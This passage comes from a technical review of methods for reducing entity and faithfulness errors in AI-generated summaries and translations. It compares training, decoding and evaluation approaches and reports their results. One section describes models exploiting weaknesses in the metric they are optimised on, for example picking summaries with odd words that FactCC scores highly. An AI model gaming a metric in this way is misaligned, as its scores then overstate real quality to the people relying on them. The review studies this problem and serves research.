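The classifier learned from reference summaries whose entities all appear in the article, paired with copies in which a program had replaced one entity with another from the article. It changed 13.3% of BART's summaries of XSum articles. Two experts judged 95 of the changed summaries, and a third checked their agreement.

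| Verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The method more than doubled the share of faithful summaries, but it also turned many extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones. If the sample is typical, the method made about 5% of all BART's summaries faithful and gave nearly 4% a new intrinsic error. The new errors are harder to find because a check that looks up each name in the source will pass them.

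Some entities had no correct replacement in the article. BART correctly wrote that Helmut Kohl had died at 87, but the article did not give his age, so the program changed it to 39, a number the article used for something else. In another case, a model correctly wrote that three fugitives had been arrested, but the program changed "three" to "two" because the article never used the word "three". Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting entities alone is not enough. Deleting an unsupported age would be safer than replacing it, but their program could not delete anything.

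### Methods for large language models

Huang, Yan and colleagues made the penalty for errors more precise than in CLIFF. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), they had four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters write summaries, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful words. This produced 111,897 training summaries. GPT-4o marked errors in 47,678 of them, and these were the models' own errors instead of synthetic ones. In unlikelihood training, the loss for a faulty summary now covers only the set H of marked tokens:

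loss = −ε · Σ log(1 − P(x)), summed over x in H

The constant ε sets the weight of faulty summaries. The same team tried two alternatives, gradient ascent and task vector negation. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked tokens. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones, then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

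The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of chat conversations. G-Eval is a score out of 5 from GPT-4o.

| Training | G-Eval | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.58 | 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.64 | 0.918 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.75 | 0.918 |
| Task vector negation | 4.76 | 0.928 |

Unlikelihood training was the most stable of the three and helped even when ε was as high as 0.7. Gradient ascent worked only when ε was about 0.01, and higher values could leave a model unable to write coherent text.

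Preference training needs no marked errors, only pairs in which one summary is better. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had each model write two similar summaries of an article and scored both with two automatic metrics. They kept a pair only if the metrics agreed on which was better, which excluded 27% to 37% of pairs. They then used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises:

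−log σ(β · [f(y_w) − f(y_l)]), where f(y) = log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

P₀ is the probability before training. y_w is the better summary and y_l is the worse one. β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one.

These are the results on XSum. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini judged the new model's summary better overall than the old model's.

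| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

BART gained almost 25 points, but the two newest models, which had less room to improve, gained less than 3 each. GPT-4o mini rated their new summaries lower because they contained fewer details. For a model that already summarises fairly well, the small gain may not justify the lost detail.

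Reinforcement learning can reward faithfulness directly, but the choice of reward matters. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about supplied documents. Rewarding only the final answer made the reasoning behind correct answers less faithful to the documents. The paper's alternative, FaithRL, also rewards individual reasoning steps and did better on this kind of question. The evaluation relied partly on LLM judges and did not cover summaries.

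Context-aware decoding requires no training. At each step, a program computes the next word's probability with and without the source, then favours words that the source makes more likely:

adjusted P(w) ∝ P(w | source)^(1+α) / P(w | no source)^α

The invented numbers below show the effect with α = 1.

| Text so far | Next name | With source | Without source | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez sued Karl | Weiss | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
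| Maria Lopez sued Karl | Braun | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The plaintiff is | Lopez | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The plaintiff is | Weiss | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The adjustment strengthens whatever the model took from the source, even if it is wrong. In the first two rows, the model's memory favours Braun, and the adjustment corrects for that. In the last two, the model has the roles in the source wrong, and the adjustment makes the error more likely. Instructing the model to use only the given text takes less compute. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this instruction roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 restored true names.

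### Names in translation

In translation, the right name may not appear in the source at all. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, which literally means "The Young Holden". A system that copied the English title or translated it word for word would get it wrong. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, set up a competition on such names, with about 50,000 test questions for translation from English into ten languages. The final score is the harmonic mean of COMET and M-ETA, the share of names that match an approved translation:

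score = 2 × COMET × M-ETA / (COMET + M-ETA)

A fluent system with a COMET score of 87 and an M-ETA of 25 would therefore score only 39.

The choice of model made a large difference. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* reports that Gemini's M-ETA was almost twice that of NLLB, a dedicated translation model, in nearly every language with results for both. Supplying the right name can also help, even with a strong model. In *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, Xu looked up names in Wikidata, a public database of entities, and gave them to a language model, which raised M-ETA by up to 63 percentage points over the baselines. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) also improved on GPT-4o this way, and gained a little more by having the model revise its own translation.

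The competition's dataset supplied both systems with the correct Wikidata entry for each name. In ordinary use, a program must first work out which entry each name refers to, and it could choose the wrong Dick Hanley. Xu also tested a version that identified the entities automatically.

### Do the models just copy more?

A model can become more faithful simply by copying sentences from the source. But copying would not suit a reader who wants a concise summary, and it doesn't prevent conflation. Song and colleagues measured copying with MINT, a score that is higher when a summary uses more of its own wording. The table shows results for PEGASUS.

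| Method | QuestEval, XSum | MINT, XSum | QuestEval, CNN and Daily Mail | MINT, CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.94 | 79.60 | 51.44 | 11.44 |
| Filtered data | 33.49 | 78.08 | 51.86 | 9.67 |
| Faithfulness-aware decoding | 34.11 | 77.39 | 52.60 | 13.61 |
| CLIFF | 33.27 | 78.51 | 51.45 | 11.23 |
| CLIFF plus altered pairs | 33.26 | 78.26 | 51.37 | 11.21 |

On XSum, every method that raised faithfulness also increased copying slightly. Filtering increased copying more noticeably on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so copying may explain part of its gain there. But faithfulness-aware decoding, which uses faithfulness scores to choose among possible wordings, raised faithfulness and reduced copying on those articles, so greater faithfulness doesn't always require more copying. The experiment didn't compare each method with an ordinary model that copies equally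 often, so it can't show how much of each gain comes from copying.

A model can also easily avoid errors by leaving things out. The coffee summary without countries and the less detailed summaries from preference training both fit this pattern. *CLIFF* offers some evidence that omission doesn't explain every improvement. Human judges compared how each method had removed errors from ordinary BART's summaries, and found that CLIFF replaced them with correct information more often than unlikelihood training did.

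### Does training on a metric teach its mistakes?

A model trained to score well on a metric may exploit the metric's weaknesses. In the *CLIFF* experiments, a program used FactCC to choose among BART's candidate summaries of XSum articles. The average FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5, but QuestEval fell slightly, from 33.09 to 32.95. The researchers found that the program sometimes picked summaries with peculiar words that FactCC scored highly. Some of the improvement was real, however, because human judges rated the chosen summary more faithful than ordinary BART's in 23.7% of comparisons and less faithful in 4.7%.

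Ye and colleagues found similar problems when training on a single metric. Training the DeepSeek model on SummaC-Conv alone lowered its AlignScore on Reddit posts from 89.1 to 85.6, while training on two metrics and discarding cases where they disagreed raised it to 90.9. In early tests, Ye and colleagues also used metric scores directly as rewards, but the models often lost other abilities unless both the model and the metric were large.

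Their main results are more convincing because they trained on SummaC-Conv and a sentence-similarity score but tested with AlignScore and FactCC. However, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and FactCC all measure whether the source supports the summary, so they may share weaknesses. The results by Huang and colleagues are more obviously weak because GPT-4o both marked the training errors and produced the G-Eval scores. If GPT-4o consistently misses some kind of error, that error will remain after training without lowering the G-Eval score. AlignScore results also improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither study had people judge the new summaries.

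### Role inversions are almost untested

None of these studies reports a separate result for role inversions. The table shows how each method would treat "Karl Weiss sued Maria Lopez".

| Method | Effect on the inverted sentence |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps it in the training data, because both names are in the source |
| Entity chains | Leaves both names in the chain, which does not record their roles |
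| CLIFF with synthetic swaps | Trains against "Karl Weiss sued Karl Weiss", but not against a full exchange |
| Altered pairs | Renames a person in both texts without changing the roles |
| Copying, placeholders, constrained search | Allow it |
| Replacing suspect names | Finds nothing to replace |
| Span-level training | Penalises it if GPT-4o marks it |
| Preference training | Penalises it if both metrics prefer the correct version |

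CLIFF could in principle train a model to avoid swapping two entities with each other, and faulty summaries with changed relations often helped it more than ones with changed names. But it averages a summary's vectors over all tokens, which could hide who did what.

Preference training may be more promising than its weak metrics suggest, because they only have to identify the better of two similar summaries. In the Greek translation experiment, even the embedding models usually ranked the correct version above the one with reversed roles. But training can benefit from such rankings only if a model reverses the roles in one of its two summaries and not in the other.

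The only direct evidence is one example from Huang and colleagues. In a chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and Robert asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline model's summary said that Robert provided the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that Robert asked for it. After task vector negation, the model wrote that Pam had provided the address, which she had not yet done, and that she had also asked Robert to help with shopping, cooking and cleaning.
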